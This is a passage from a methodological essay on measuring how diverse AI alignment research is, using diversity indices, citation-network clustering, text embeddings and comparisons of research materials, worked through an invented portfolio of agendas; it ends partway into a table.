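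Real research seems unlikely to fit a tree. Someone who uses interpretability to improve training on human feedback is close to both A and D, which are far from each other. Stirling makes this criticism of Weitzman's index, arguing that differences in science and technology reflect webs of relationships rather than separate branches.

Weitzman diversity uses variety and disparity but not balance, so it can disagree sharply with the other indices. Suppose ten new agendas appear, each with 0.1 per cent of the money and nothing in common with any other agenda. Weitzman diversity rises from 2.5 to 12.5, while Rao-Stirling diversity rises only from 0.40 to 0.41. If instead A grew to 95 per cent of the money and the other five shrank to 1 per cent each, Weitzman diversity would stay at 2.5 and Rao-Stirling diversity would fall to 0.05.

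Weitzman diversity is better for assessing which ideas someone is still working on. This matters because a neglected approach can be scaled up later if a popular one fails. But the index fully counts an agenda even if it consists of one part-time researcher. Rao-Stirling diversity is better for assessing where the effort is going.

### The Vendi score

All of these indices need categories, but the Vendi score can be calculated without them, using the similarity between each pair of items, such as papers. *The Vendi Score* (Friedman and Dieng, 2022) introduced it for judging whether a machine-learning model produces varied outputs.

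For n items, one divides the n × n similarity matrix by n and finds the n eigenvalues of the result, which describe how much of the matrix's pattern lies along each of n independent directions. The eigenvalues add up to 1 and are never negative if the similarity function meets a technical condition, so one can treat them as shares. The score is e raised to the power of their Shannon entropy. It runs from 1 for identical items to n for items with nothing in common. The score treats identical items as one, so splitting a label makes no difference here either.

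For two items with a similarity of 0.5, the eigenvalues are 0.75 and 0.25, which gives a Vendi score of 1.75. The Leinster-Cobbold number is 1.33. The two differ because the Leinster-Cobbold formula uses only each item's average similarity to the whole set. Friedman and Dieng object that this misses correlations between features, which the eigenvalues take into account. In their toy example, items differ in shape and colour, and the Vendi score is highest when the two features are independent.

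Friedman and Dieng also define a version of the Vendi Score that gives items unequal weights. For the six agendas, this score is 3.2, while the Leinster-Cobbold number of the same order is 1.8. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends the score to other orders. At order 2, the agendas have a Vendi Score of 2.2 and a Leinster-Cobbold number of 1.7. The results of the two indices are not interchangeable, even though both are effective numbers that account for variety, balance and disparity.

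### How far the answer depends on the similarities

The drop from 4.9 to 1.7 came entirely from values that an imaginary observer made up. Changing these values changes the order-2 effective number as follows.

| Among A, B and C | Between D and E | Between the two groups | Effective number | Rao-Stirling diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 4.9 | 0.80 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0 | 2.3 | 0.56 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.9 | 0.48 |
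| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.7 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 0.35 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.3 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.1 | 0.10 |

The similarity between the two groups affects the result most, because the pairs it covers involve the most money. Raising it from 0 to 0.8 lowers the effective number from 2.3 to 1.3. By contrast, the effective number stays between 1.6 and 1.7 for any similarity between D and E. An observer with limited time should therefore argue about the similarity of the large agendas first. The last row shows the result of classifying agendas only by whether they assume that future AI will resemble today's language models, which makes A to E one agenda.

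Comparisons between spending plans can be more robust than the level of the similarity-weighted number. Suppose a funder moves 5 per cent of the portfolio out of A. The HHI gives the same effective number, 5.0, whether the money goes to B or to D. The similarity-weighted number barely changes if the money goes to B, but rises to 1.72 if it goes to D and to 1.86 if it goes to F. The ranking of F over D over B holds as long as F resembles A less than D does, and D less than B does, by a reasonable margin. The ranking does not measure the quality of the work in F.

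Several methods can fill in the matrix with less guesswork. Leinster's book *Entropy and Diversity* (2020) describes one for species, in which the similarity between two species is the fraction of listed traits that both have or both lack. One could do the same with yes-or-no questions about agendas, such as whether the researchers train a model or prove theorems. The choice of questions then determines the result. Since shared absences count, adding enough questions whose answer is "no" for every agenda would push all the similarities towards 1.

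Researchers who start from distances in citations or texts also have to convert them to similarities. *Representational Rényi heterogeneity* gives a common conversion, similarity = e^(−u × distance), where the analyst picks the scaling factor u. If the portfolio's distances are 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 and 1, as above, the effective number is 1.4 with u = 1 and 2.3 with u = 3, so a published value would be hard to interpret without its u.

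### AI research up to 2020

The most thorough application of these indices covers AI research as a whole, of which alignment is a small part. Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2022), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, downloaded all 1.84 million articles posted on the preprint server arXiv up to August 2020. To find the AI articles, they took just under 89,000 articles from four core AI categories, identified the terms unusually common in them, and searched the other categories for articles that used those terms often. By the first half of 2020, AI articles made up 20 per cent of everything posted on the server.

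Klinger and colleagues identified topics with a stochastic block model, which treats the words in the abstracts as a network, linking words that occur together, and finds communities within it. The model determines the number of topics. It produced 750, of which they discarded 193 as too generic or too hard to interpret. They measured the distance between two topics by how often the topics occur in the same articles.

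That definition of distance can miss relabelled work. If two rival groups use different names for one method, and neither mentions the other's name for it, the names will rarely occur together and the topics will look far apart. The definition also makes two quite different techniques look close if researchers routinely combine them.

Klinger and colleagues calculated three families of index with three settings each:

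| Family | Settings |
|---|---|
| Balance | HHI of topics; HHI of articles by their main topic; Shannon entropy of topics |
| Weitzman | Three definitions of distance (cosine, Chebyshev and Jaccard) |
| Rao-Stirling | Topics with cosine distance; topics with correlation distance; articles by their main topic with cosine distance |

The balance and Rao-Stirling indices rose strongly after 2012, then stagnated from 2017. Weitzman diversity rose and levelled off earlier, and in one setting it dropped in 2020. Klinger and colleagues suspect this drop occurred because some months of that year were missing from the data. They put every series on a common scale, so the curves show when diversity changed but not by how many effective topics.

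### Larger corpora show more topics

A field's growth complicates any comparison over time, because larger samples of papers include more of its rare topics. If a topic makes up 0.1 per cent of the field's papers, the chance that a random sample of n papers includes at least one on that topic is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is about 10 per cent for 100 papers, 63 per cent for 1,000 and nearly 100 per cent for 10,000. If a field has 50 topics of this size, an analyst would find about 5 of them in the smallest sample and all 50 in the largest, even if what people work on hasn't changed.

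The effect is strongest for Weitzman diversity, because every newly visible topic adds its full distance. Klinger and colleagues modelled the diversity of individual organisations from the number of papers, the year, and whether the organisation was a company. These three variables explained 91 to 97 per cent of the variation in Weitzman diversity, compared with 32 to 58 per cent for Rao-Stirling diversity. The number of papers was the main predictor, so a raw Weitzman score largely reflects how many papers an organisation has published.

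The usual correction is to draw many random samples of the same size from each group, calculate the index for each sample, and average the results for each group. In one robustness test, Klinger and colleagues drew 1,000 papers from each year between 2010 and 2020. They also fitted a new topic model to this balanced set, because 60 per cent of the papers in the full corpus were from after 2018, and a model trained on it might describe recent topics in finer detail than old ones. Two further tests replaced the definition of AI and the topic model. Each test had twenty runs with between 200 and 400 topics. The results generally showed the same rise in diversity in the mid-2010s, followed by stagnation and in some cases decline, although some Weitzman curves differed.

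Equal sampling measures proportions. If a field grows tenfold and keeps the same mix, it may have ten times as many people pursuing each rare approach, and some approaches that nobody pursued before. Equal sampling is designed to remove this gain. Klinger and colleagues acknowledge that some of their measures may understate the range of ideas in a growing community. The absolute count also matters to someone who wants at least one serious attempt at each approach.

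Sampling also needs enough papers. With the Shallow Review's lists, a fair comparison of the variety within sparse coding and safeguards would use samples of at most 6 papers, too few to find much.

### Companies and everyone else

Klinger and colleagues used the same correction to compare articles involving a company with the rest of the corpus after 2015. They drew 1,000 articles from each group, 30 times for each index. The company articles were less diverse in all nine settings. Sixty per cent of the articles involving a company also had an author at an educational institution, so this is not quite a comparison of companies with universities.

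The evidence is weaker for individual organisations. The model covered 188 of them, each with at least 75 AI publications, over three years. Being a company was associated with lower diversity in eight of the nine settings, but only two of those estimates were more than twice their standard error, a common threshold for statistical significance. Some of the gaps were larger in a second version with a separate term for each organisation, but that version is hard to interpret because organisations do not switch between being a company and being something else.

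The narrowest profiles included Google and Microsoft, but also MIT, Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley, though the margins of error were wide. The companies concentrated on language, computer vision and information retrieval, and did less on symbolic methods, health and ethics. Their articles also received about twice as many citations on average (26.5 against 13.6), and Klinger and colleagues speculate that this could spread a narrow focus to others. An organisation's breadth is a poor guide to the field's, because every laboratory could broaden its work while converging on the same topics as the others.

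### Evidence since 2020

Language models have since transformed the field, so these results describe an earlier period. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, counted topics in 80,814 papers from five leading AI conferences between 2017 and 2025. Fewer than 340 papers a year had a language-model keyword up to 2022, but 944 did in 2023 and 3,720 in 2025, about 19 per cent of that year's total. They conclude that research is concentrating on fewer dominant themes, most clearly at ACL, the main conference on language processing. New subtopics also formed, such as mechanistic interpretability, the reverse engineering of neural networks, which grew from 13 papers in 2023 to 100 in 2025.

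Du, Huang and colleagues (2026) reach the opposite conclusion in *Paper Espresso*, that AI research "is broadening, not converging". They used a language model to label 13,388 popular papers from May 2023 to April 2026, and the entropy of the labels stayed around 7.9 bits, equivalent to about 240 equally common topics. But the labels were free text, so "VLMs" and "Vision-Language Models" counted as two topics. After they merged such variants, five topics covered 56 per cent of the papers, and three of those five were large language models, vision-language models and multimodal language models. A similarity-weighted index would discount the overlap among these three as well as the variant labels. The number of papers per month also grew from 259 to a peak of 923, which should have produced more labels even without any broadening, so flat entropy is weak evidence that the field broadened.

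*Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) also points towards narrowing. It uses the average distance between pairs of papers, which is in effect Rao-Stirling diversity with every paper as its own category. It finds that computer science papers have grown more alike and attributes this to the field's established convergence on areas such as deep learning and generative AI. Some of the measured similarity comes from format, so the researchers filtered out 105 stock phrases.

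*The AI research space shapes country academic performance* (2026) sorts AI papers into 150 topics and finds that inequality between topics fell until about 2012 and then rose. The paper describes this as consistent with earlier findings of narrowing, but the timing conflicts with Klinger and colleagues' results, in which balance indices improved strongly after 2012 and stalled only in 2017. The two studies used different topics, and inequality among a fixed set of 150 topics measures only balance. Recent evidence mostly suggests that research has narrowed around language models, but the estimated start date still depends on the topic list and the index.

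## Clustering the citation network

The similarities in the invented portfolio's matrix were guesses, but reference lists provide evidence of similarity, because researchers who build on the same work usually cite it. If two agendas differ only in name, their papers should cite one another, or the same earlier work, about as often as papers within either agenda do.

A citation cluster is a group of papers with denser citation links to one another than to the rest of the network. An analyst looks for clusters without using the agendas' labels, then checks how well the clusters match those labels.

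### From reference lists to links

The analyst first has to choose a corpus. Bibliographic databases cover journals, conferences and preprints, but alignment researchers also publish on web forums and company blogs. *Researching Alignment Research* (Kirchner et al., 2022) collected work from several of these sources and found several subfields emerging in parallel, though it grouped the work by textual similarity, not citations. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) added preprints from 35 labs and individual researchers to its collection of safety papers because so much recent work skips peer review. An analyst can also include forum posts by treating their hyperlinks as citations, but a post with two links provides little data for clustering, and work that companies never publish can't be included.

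There are three common ways to link the papers:

- Direct citation links a paper to each paper it cites.
- Bibliographic coupling links two papers that cite the same work.
- Co-citation links two works that some later paper cites together.

Put the citing papers in the rows of a table M and the cited works in its columns, with a 1 for every citation and a 0 elsewhere. Then, as *Multiplex coupling* (2026) explains, the product MMᵀ gives the number of references that each pair of papers shares, and MᵀM gives the number of papers that cite each pair of works. (Mᵀ is M with its rows and columns swapped.)

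Co-citation leaves out recent papers that nobody has cited yet, which *A comparison of citation-based clustering and topic modeling for science mapping* (2023) gives as a reason to reserve it for older literature. Coupling works from the day a paper appears because it uses the paper's own reference list, but its links never change afterwards. *Quantifying the changing role of past publications* (2016) points out that a dying field therefore stays in a coupling network with its links undiminished, while it gradually disappears from a co-citation network. Coupling seems the better default for alignment, where much of the literature is only a few years old, and restricting it to recent papers excludes agendas that are no longer active.

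Different tests have found different types of citation analysis to be the most accurate. Klavans and Boyack (2015), in *Which type of citation analysis generates the most accurate taxonomy*, found direct citation the most accurate for long-run classifications, whereas in an earlier study of a five-year window they had favoured coupling. They counted a clustering as more accurate if it concentrated papers' references in fewer clusters. This is a reasonable test of whether clusters follow the literature, but not of whether the papers in a cluster use the same methods.

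Raw counts of shared references favour papers with long reference lists, so the analyst normalises them. *Frozen Footprints* (2008) describes the cosine measure, which for coupling is

similarity = shared references / √(references in paper 1 × references in paper 2)

Two papers with 20 and 45 references that share 6 have a similarity of 6/√(20 × 45) = 0.20. If the second paper were a survey with 500 references, the same 6 shared references would give a similarity of only 0.06.

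### A network of ten papers

This example uses ten papers from the invented portfolio: A1 to A3 on training with human feedback, B1 to B3 on training with AI feedback, and D1 to D4 on interpretability. Two papers are linked if either cites the other. Every paper is linked to every other paper in its agenda, which gives 3 links in A, 3 in B and 6 in D. Four more links join A to B (A1–B1, A1–B2, A2–B2 and A3–B3), and one joins A3 to D1, for a total of 17.

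Modularity is a score for any proposed division of a network into clusters. Traag, Waltman and van Eck (2018), in *From Louvain to Leiden*, give a version with a resolution parameter, γ. Counting each link once, it is

Q = the sum, over all clusters c, of L_c/m − γ × (K_c/2m)²

Here m is the number of links in the network, L_c is the number inside cluster c, and K_c is the number of link ends attached to the cluster's papers. L_c/m is the share of all links that fall inside the cluster. (K_c/2m)² is the share expected there if links joined papers at random while every paper kept its number of links. Q is therefore the surplus of internal links over chance, and a higher γ raises the surplus required.

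| Proposed clusters | Q at γ = 1 | Q at γ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and D separate | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| A and B together, D separate | 0.41 | 0.15 |
| All ten papers together | 0 | −0.50 |

At the standard setting of γ = 1, the best division puts A and B in one cluster. The A papers have 11 link ends and the B papers have 10, so we would expect 11 × 10/34 = 3.2 links between them by chance, and there are 4. The two agendas separate once γ exceeds 1.24. At γ = 1.5, for example, they would need more than 4.9 links to stay together. The research is the same at every setting, so an analyst should try a range of settings and report which agendas stay together over most of it.

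The threshold for merging A and B also depends on the rest of the corpus. Suppose A and B kept the same links in a network with 1,000 links. Chance would then put only 110/2,000 = 0.055 links between them, so a single citation would merge them. This tendency of modularity to merge small communities into larger ones is called the resolution limit. It is a serious problem here because a large corpus could make small, quite distinct agendas look like one.

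Traag and colleagues describe the constant Potts model, an alternative score without this limit. It scores each cluster as the number of links inside it minus γ times the number of pairs of papers in it, so γ is a density threshold. A and B have 4 links between them out of 9 possible pairs, a density of 0.44. They merge at any γ below that and separate at any γ above it, however large the rest of the corpus is.

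Thousands of papers can be divided in too many ways to score them all, so analysts use a search algorithm. The Leiden algorithm starts with each paper in its own cluster and moves papers one at a time wherever the move raises the score. It then may split each cluster into smaller, well-connected parts. Next it treats each part as a single node and repeats the process until the score stops rising. Some of its choices are random, so it is worth running several times.

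Re-examining the clusters corrects a fault in Louvain, an older algorithm. Louvain can move a paper out of a cluster when that paper was the only link between two parts of it, leaving the parts in one cluster but disconnected from each other. In experiments by Traag and colleagues, up to 25 per cent of Louvain's clusters were badly connected and up to 16 per cent were disconnected. A study of research agendas that used Louvain could therefore put two labels in one cluster even though no chain of citations within the cluster connects them.

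### Scoring the match with the labels

The ten papers have three labels, which cover 3, 3 and 4 papers, but clustering at γ = 1 produces two clusters, of 6 and 4 papers. Two common measures quantify how well the clusters match the labels.

Normalised mutual information, or NMI, uses Shannon entropy. Mutual information is the average reduction in surprise about a paper's label when one learns its cluster. NMI divides it by the average of the two entropies:

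NMI = 2 × mutual information / (entropy of labels + entropy of clusters)

The labels have an entropy of 1.09 and the clusters 0.67. The mutual information is also 0.67, because the label always determines the cluster. Dividing it by the mean of the two entropies gives a normalized mutual information (NMI) of 0.76, where 1 would be a perfect match. Some analysts divide by the larger or the smaller entropy instead, which here would give 0.62 or 1.00, so a published NMI should be reported with its formula.

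The adjusted Rand index, or ARI, counts pairs of papers. Of the 45 possible pairs, 12 share a label, 21 share a cluster and 12 share both. If the clusters were random groups of the same sizes, 12 × 21/45 = 5.6 pairs would share both on average. The index is

ARI = (pairs sharing both − expected pairs) / (average of the two counts − expected pairs)

which is (12 − 5.6)/(16.5 − 5.6) = 0.59. A perfect match again scores 1, and chance scores 0 on average.

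ARI is safer than NMI because it corrects for chance. A useless clustering that put each of the ten papers in its own cluster would have an ARI of 0 but an NMI of 0.64. Neither measure shows which labels merged or split, so the analyst also needs the table of labels against clusters. Choosing γ to maximise the match between labels and clusters would be a mistake. Both measures reach 1 at γ = 1.5, but only because that setting happens to reproduce the labels.

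### Reading the mismatches

When two labels fall in the same cluster, like A and B, it suggests that the agendas draw on the same literature and may be a case of the jangle fallacy. If a clustering of the whole invented portfolio put A with B and D with E, and left C and F on their own, the clusters would have shares of 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05. Their effective number would be 2.7, between the 4.9 for the labels and the 1.7 for the guessed similarities. Debate would count as wholly distinct if its papers mostly cited one another, even though it relies on a judge's verdict, as A and B do.

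When one label appears in several clusters, that suggests the jingle fallacy, in which one word covers several projects. *Who Cares About Trust*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), found "safety", "reliability" and "robustness" spread widely across clusters of AI research, and "interpretability" in fewer of them. The spread can also be an artefact of the clustering, since *Multiplex coupling* cites a finding that separate co-citation clusters sometimes represent the same specialty.

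Many clusters may also cite the same few foundational papers. This suggests that different current work has a common starting point, and perhaps a shared premise that could fail for all of it. *Multiplex coupling* distinguishes a field's research fronts, which coupling finds, from its intellectual base, which co-citation finds, and a field can have many fronts on one base. Foundational papers also distort coupling. If all ten papers above cited the same classic, that one reference would link all 45 pairs, so it makes sense to give widely cited references less weight. A citation to a classic is also weak evidence of dependence, because people often cite one in an introduction and never use it again.

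Toner and Acharya (2022), in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, looked for safety research in CSET's citation-based map of the scientific literature. They searched for keywords from three areas:

- robustness, or keeping a system from failing under attack or in unfamiliar conditions;
- interpretability;
- reward learning, in which a system learns what its objective should be.

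In 42 clusters, at least 5 per cent of papers used one of the keywords and at least half were about AI. Reading titles and abstracts narrowed these to eight clusters with 15,197 papers.

Three of the eight clusters were about robustness, two about interpretability and three about reward learning. The largest, with 4,406 papers, was almost entirely about adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a system fail. The other two robustness clusters also contained work on adversarial examples. Interpretability had a cluster of 3,521 papers on a range of techniques and another of 1,483 on extracting decision rules from neural networks. The most cited interpretability paper was about visualising image-recognition networks, while the two most cited robustness papers were about adversarial examples, so the two areas seem to have had separate foundations as well as separate clusters.

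Toner and Acharya's citation clustering of safety research is a weak test of whether agendas differ. They chose the three areas beforehand and discarded clusters with too little safety work, which excluded alignment papers inside general machine-learning clusters. They caution that this probably left out some reward-learning work. The clusters also predate ChatGPT and most of today's agendas. They were unstable too, since CSET updated its map before the brief came out and the eight clusters no longer existed in their original form, though each had a fairly similar successor.

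### The divide between safety and ethics

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how separate AI safety is from AI ethics, which studies harms such as discrimination and surveillance. They used co-authorship instead of citations, which they consider a noisy sign of influence. They also fixed the two groups in advance rather than searching for clusters.

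The initial dataset contained 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. A paper stayed in if it contained any of 114 safety keywords, such as "reward hacking", or 102 ethics keywords, such as "algorithmic bias", and if a language model then judged safety or ethics to be its main topic. That left 6,442 papers. Each paper's score was its number of safety keywords divided by its number of keywords of both kinds. Papers with a score of 1 were classed as pure safety (2,874), those with a score of 0 as pure ethics (2,959), and the rest as mixed (609). Authors were scored the same way, using all their papers.

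Homophily is the share of links that join two members of the same group. It was 83.1 per cent in the author network, which links co-authors and includes only the 4,564 authors with at least two papers. It was 71.2 per cent in the paper network, which links papers that share an author.

A null model shows how much clustering would occur without any real division. Roytburg and Miller compared the homophily of the author network with two null models. One shuffled the safety and ethics labels but left the network unchanged. The other kept each author's number of links but randomised which authors those links went to. The observed homophily was far higher than under either model.

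The membership of the two groups is less clear. In the network, 51 per cent of authors were mixed. A pure safety author cannot have written a paper with a pure ethics author, since any keyword in that paper would make at least one of them mixed. Homophily among pure authors alone would therefore be 100 per cent. The published percentages (73.5 per cent within safety, 68.2 within ethics and 83.1 overall) fit a two-way division exactly, so the calculation probably assigned mixed authors to the side they leaned towards. If so, Roytburg and Miller overstate the result when they say that four in five collaborations are between authors who focus exclusively on one field.

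On that reading, random links between groups of these sizes would produce a homophily of about 51 per cent in the author network and 52 per cent in the paper network. The excess over chance, which is the modularity at γ = 1, is about 0.33 for authors and 0.19 for papers. The divide looks real, but it is much weaker between papers than between authors.

Roytburg and Miller also removed the best-connected authors to see how much the links between the fields depended on them. Removing 400 raised homophily from 83.1 to 90.7 per cent in the author network and from 71.2 to 74.7 per cent in the paper network. Within the paper network, safety homophily rose from 46.5 to 62.0 per cent, while ethics homophily fell from 61.6 to 56.7 per cent. These authors apparently supplied many of the links between safety papers and other papers.

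The claim that the connection between safety and ethics researchers is unusually fragile has less support. It rests on how many of the shortest chains of co-authors between the two groups pass through the 5 per cent of authors with the most links.

| Authors removed | Observed | Labels shuffled | Links randomised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |
| 100 | 81.8% | 77.5% | 44.2% |
| 200 | 50.8% | 47.5% | 18.3% |

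With random labels, 86.4 per cent of the chains still pass through the top 5 per cent. Most of the concentration therefore comes from the structure of co-authorship networks, in which a few people write with many others, and has little to do with safety and ethics. Roytburg and Miller write that connectivity collapses much faster than in their null models, but in these figures the observed share falls by 37 points, which is less than the falls of 39 and 59 points in the null models.

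Distances between researchers give a similar result. Chains of at most five co-authorship links connect 16.9 per cent of safety–ethics pairs, compared with 21.5 per cent when researchers are labelled at random. But they connect only 15.0 per cent of pairs within ethics, so by this measure ethics researchers are no closer to one another than to safety researchers.

The study tests only the division between safety and ethics. Nearly all of the invented portfolio would fall on the safety side, so a homophily of 83.1 per cent is compatible with either six distinct alignment agendas or one agenda under six names. *What holds AI safety together?* maps co-authorship among 200 papers within AI safety, and a commenter suggested citation analysis to complement it. The Shallow Review's lists of papers by agenda would supply the labels for that analysis.

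### Why researchers cite

Citations reflect social ties as well as intellectual ones, because people cite their colleagues, their supervisors and themselves. An easy check is to repeat the clustering without links between papers that share an author. Suppose A2 and B2 share an author, and so do A3 and B3. Deleting those two links leaves two between A and B, fewer than the 2.4 now expected by chance, so the agendas separate even at γ = 1. If clusters break up when these links are removed, they partly reflected who works with whom.

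Papers also cite work they reject. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used a language model to rate how each of 3,536 safety and ethics papers treated the other field. By these ratings, 75 per cent of ethics papers and 60 per cent of safety papers never referred to the other field. Of the ethics papers that did refer to safety, 5.5 per cent rejected its framing outright, compared with 0.9 per cent of the safety papers that referred to ethics. In both directions, more than four in five of the references came in papers that did not engage with the other field in any depth. Passing mentions therefore seem likely to create more misleading links than hostile ones do.

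An analyst can classify the purpose of each citation and keep only the citations where a paper uses the cited method, but this is difficult to do reliably. When Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh rated a subset of the papers, their initial agreement with the model was modest, with a kappa of 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration (kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance). Kappa rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's reasons and revised some of their own ratings.

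Citation clustering can also separate groups that use the same method but don't cite each other because they are unaware of each other's work. For anyone looking for relabelled work, this is more worrying than the opposite error. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that separate communities may rediscover each other's concepts and tools, and they find that both safety and ethics researchers study how to elicit human preferences and build them into AI systems. Clustering can also miss that groups rely on the same kind of evidence. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) classified 69,290 conference papers with the help of language models and found that 94 per cent of the safety papers relied on automated metrics, a similarity that could extend across many citation clusters.

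Combining citations with the wording of papers helps with some of this. *Seed-based information retrieval in networks of research publications* (2024) tested how well each type of citation link finds the papers that belong in a systematic review. Co-citation did best alone, all three types together did better, and the results suggested that adding text would improve retrieval further. *Multiplex coupling* describes a test on nine million biomedical documents in which direct citation plus text similarity gave the most accurate clusters. Citation-only and text-only clusters differed more in their contents than in their accuracy, so each picked up relationships that the other missed. CSET's map now combines citation and text links, though the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), which runs the map, cautions in its *Documentation* that a human expert might still group some of the papers differently.

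## Comparing texts, models, datasets and benchmarks

Research groups that never cite each other may still describe their work in similar words or run their experiments on the same models and test questions. An analyst can use either kind of overlap to fill in the similarity matrix from which the diversity indices are calculated.

### Counting words

The simplest way to compare texts is to count how often two terms appear in the same paper. Suppose that, out of 400 papers, 40 mention "exploration" and 50 mention "constraint". By chance, we would expect 40 × 50/400 = 5 papers to mention both. If 20 do, a clustering program will tend to group the terms.

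Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, mapped 383 mostly peer-reviewed papers this way. They searched two databases for papers that combined an AI term with a word beginning "safe", "robust" or "align", and used 11 influential papers as starting points for finding others. The search closed on 1 November 2023. Terms from the titles and abstracts formed four clusters:

- people and society, including trust, accountability and safety assurance;
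- safe reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error under constraints;
- supervised learning, mostly classifiers that have to cope with noise and outliers;
- adversarial attacks on neural networks, and defences against them.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh take the clusters as a strong reason to see AI safety as an extension of ordinary safety engineering. Their search probably helped produce those clusters. The search term "robust" brings in a lot of work on noisy data, and the focus on peer review leaves out forum posts and most preprints, as they acknowledge. The map also mixes levels of difference, since safe reinforcement learning is a method, adversarial attack is a target problem, and concern for society is closer to a motive, so it can't show whether two agendas share a method.

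Topic models treat each paper as a mixture of topics and each topic as a set of words with probabilities. Two papers count as similar if they have similar mixtures. The block model that Klinger and colleagues used on AI abstracts is of this type. Like the previous approach, topic models depend on exact words, so papers that use the same method under different names can still look different.

### Embeddings of abstracts

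Embeddings deal better with synonyms. A language model converts each text into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers, and its training gives texts with similar meanings vectors that point in similar directions. The usual measure for two vectors u and v is

cosine similarity = (u · v) / (length of u × length of v)

which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

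In *Whose fairness?*, Shrestha, Gautam and colleagues (2026) tested whether embeddings reproduce a human-made taxonomy. They sorted 692 papers on AI bias by hand into five domains: general fairness, language models, health, recommender systems, and graph-based methods. They then embedded the abstracts, compressed each vector from 768 numbers to two, and ran a program to find dense groups of points.

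Tuned settings produced four clusters, which matched the hand-assigned domains with an adjusted Rand index of 0.53. The default settings for the compression step produced three, and the index fell to 0.36. Both figures compare clusters with the domains, so neither measures how well the two clusterings agree with each other.

Shrestha and colleagues treat the second run as confirmation because its match is still well above chance. That supports the modest claim that the domains aren't arbitrary, but the change from four clusters to three matters for counting agendas. In the three-cluster version, four of the domains each fell mainly into one cluster, so at least two of them must have shared one. The 0.53 is also somewhat inflated, because the tuning favoured whichever embedding model and compression settings best separated the hand-assigned domains. The labels therefore influenced the clusters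 before the two were compared.

The graph-based papers, which use networks of related items, are the most informative part of the study. They form the domain most clearly defined by method, and the only one in which no cluster held a majority of the papers. The 38 papers split 18, 12, 7 and 1 across the four clusters. Shrestha and colleagues conclude that graph methods are a tool researchers apply in many areas. Their result also suggests that embeddings of abstracts reflect a paper's topic more closely than its method.

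This may partly explain why the Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety found automated clustering unsatisfactory. The review judged the clusters by eye and gives no score, so they may have been poor, or they may have been reasonable groupings that cut across the agendas people recognise. Specialised embeddings, which the review was still considering, could help in the second case.

### Why abstracts reproduce labels

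An abstract usually names the agenda, states the problem in that agenda's standard phrases, and describes the method in a sentence or two. Its embedding therefore contains a good deal of information about the label, so using it to test whether the label marks a real difference is circular. *What are we really measuring?* describes a similar confound in psychological questionnaires, arguing that two sets of questions can look like separate traits merely because they use different vocabularies.

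One remedy is to delete the agenda names and embed only the passages that describe what the researchers did. Splitting agenda A of the invented portfolio into three labels raised the effective number of agendas from 4.9 to 6.9 when every label counted as completely distinct. If embedding the abstracts gave the three labels a pairwise similarity of 0.55, the effective number would be 5.6. If embedding only the methods sections gave 0.9, it would be 5.0, close to the original 4.9.

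Those similarities are made up, and methods sections have their own problems. Papers on formal agent theory consist largely of proofs, and forum posts often have no methods section at all. Technical terms differ between communities even after agenda names are removed. Two unrelated experiments can look alike because both papers list the same hardware and sampling settings. An analyst should first check the embedding on known cases, such as the Shallow Review's three entries that involve steering a model through its internal activations. If the embedding doesn't place their methods sections close together, it is unsuitable for finding less obvious duplicates.

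### A tested method from psychology

Psychologists have used embeddings to look for duplicate constructs. *Escaping the Jingle-Jangle Jungle* gives "grit" and "conscientiousness" as an example of two labels that may cover one trait. In *Semantic embeddings reveal and address taxonomic incommensurability in psychological measurement*, Wulff and Mata (2025) searched for such cases among 459 personality scales. Each scale is a set of statements that people rate by how well they describe them.

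They embedded all 4,452 statements and averaged the vectors within each scale. They embedded the scales' labels separately, so every pair of scales had one similarity score for content and another for names. A pair was a candidate for the jangle fallacy if its content was very similar (a cosine of at least 0.64) but its names were dissimilar (below 0.25). It was a candidate for the jingle fallacy if its names scored above 0.50 but its content scored below 0.37.

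This produced 164 jangle candidates and 340 jingle candidates. One jangle pair was "happiness" in one questionnaire and "forcefulness" in another; both scales consist largely of statements about self-confidence. One jingle pair consisted of two scales called "orderliness", one about tidiness and the other about liking routine. Most jangle pairs shared some statements word for word, but seven shared none.

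The counts depend on the thresholds, which Wulff and Mata call arbitrary but principled. They assumed that the scales measure between 5 and 100 distinct traits and worked out the cosines this would imply. They also found that merging labels removes jangle but creates jingle, while splitting them does the opposite. One solution reduced the number of labels from 277 to 68 and the number of candidate fallacies by 58 per cent, to 228.

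They tested whether their method captures more than wording by checking it against people's answers. If two scales measure the same trait, people who score high on one should score high on the other. For questions that the embedding model had not seen in training, the predicted correlations between scales correlated at 0.63 with the observed ones. However, the predictions ignored direction, so a scale for calmness and a scale for anxiety could count as the same. An embedding of research papers could similarly place a method close to its refutation.

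Alignment agendas have no questionnaire data from thousands of people, but most leave a record of the models and tests their researchers used. That record doesn't depend on how anyone describes the work.

### Recording research materials

For each paper, an analyst can list the models studied, the datasets and benchmarks, the grader, and any AI tools used in the research. A benchmark is a standard set of tasks with a scoring rule. The grader applies that rule and can be a person, a simple program or another language model.

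The Jaccard index then measures the overlap between two lists:

Jaccard index = items on both lists / items on at least one list

The agendas in the invented portfolio use these materials, where M1 to M3 are language models, T and S are benchmarks, and X is an AI research assistant.

| Agenda | Models studied | Datasets and benchmarks | Grader | Assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
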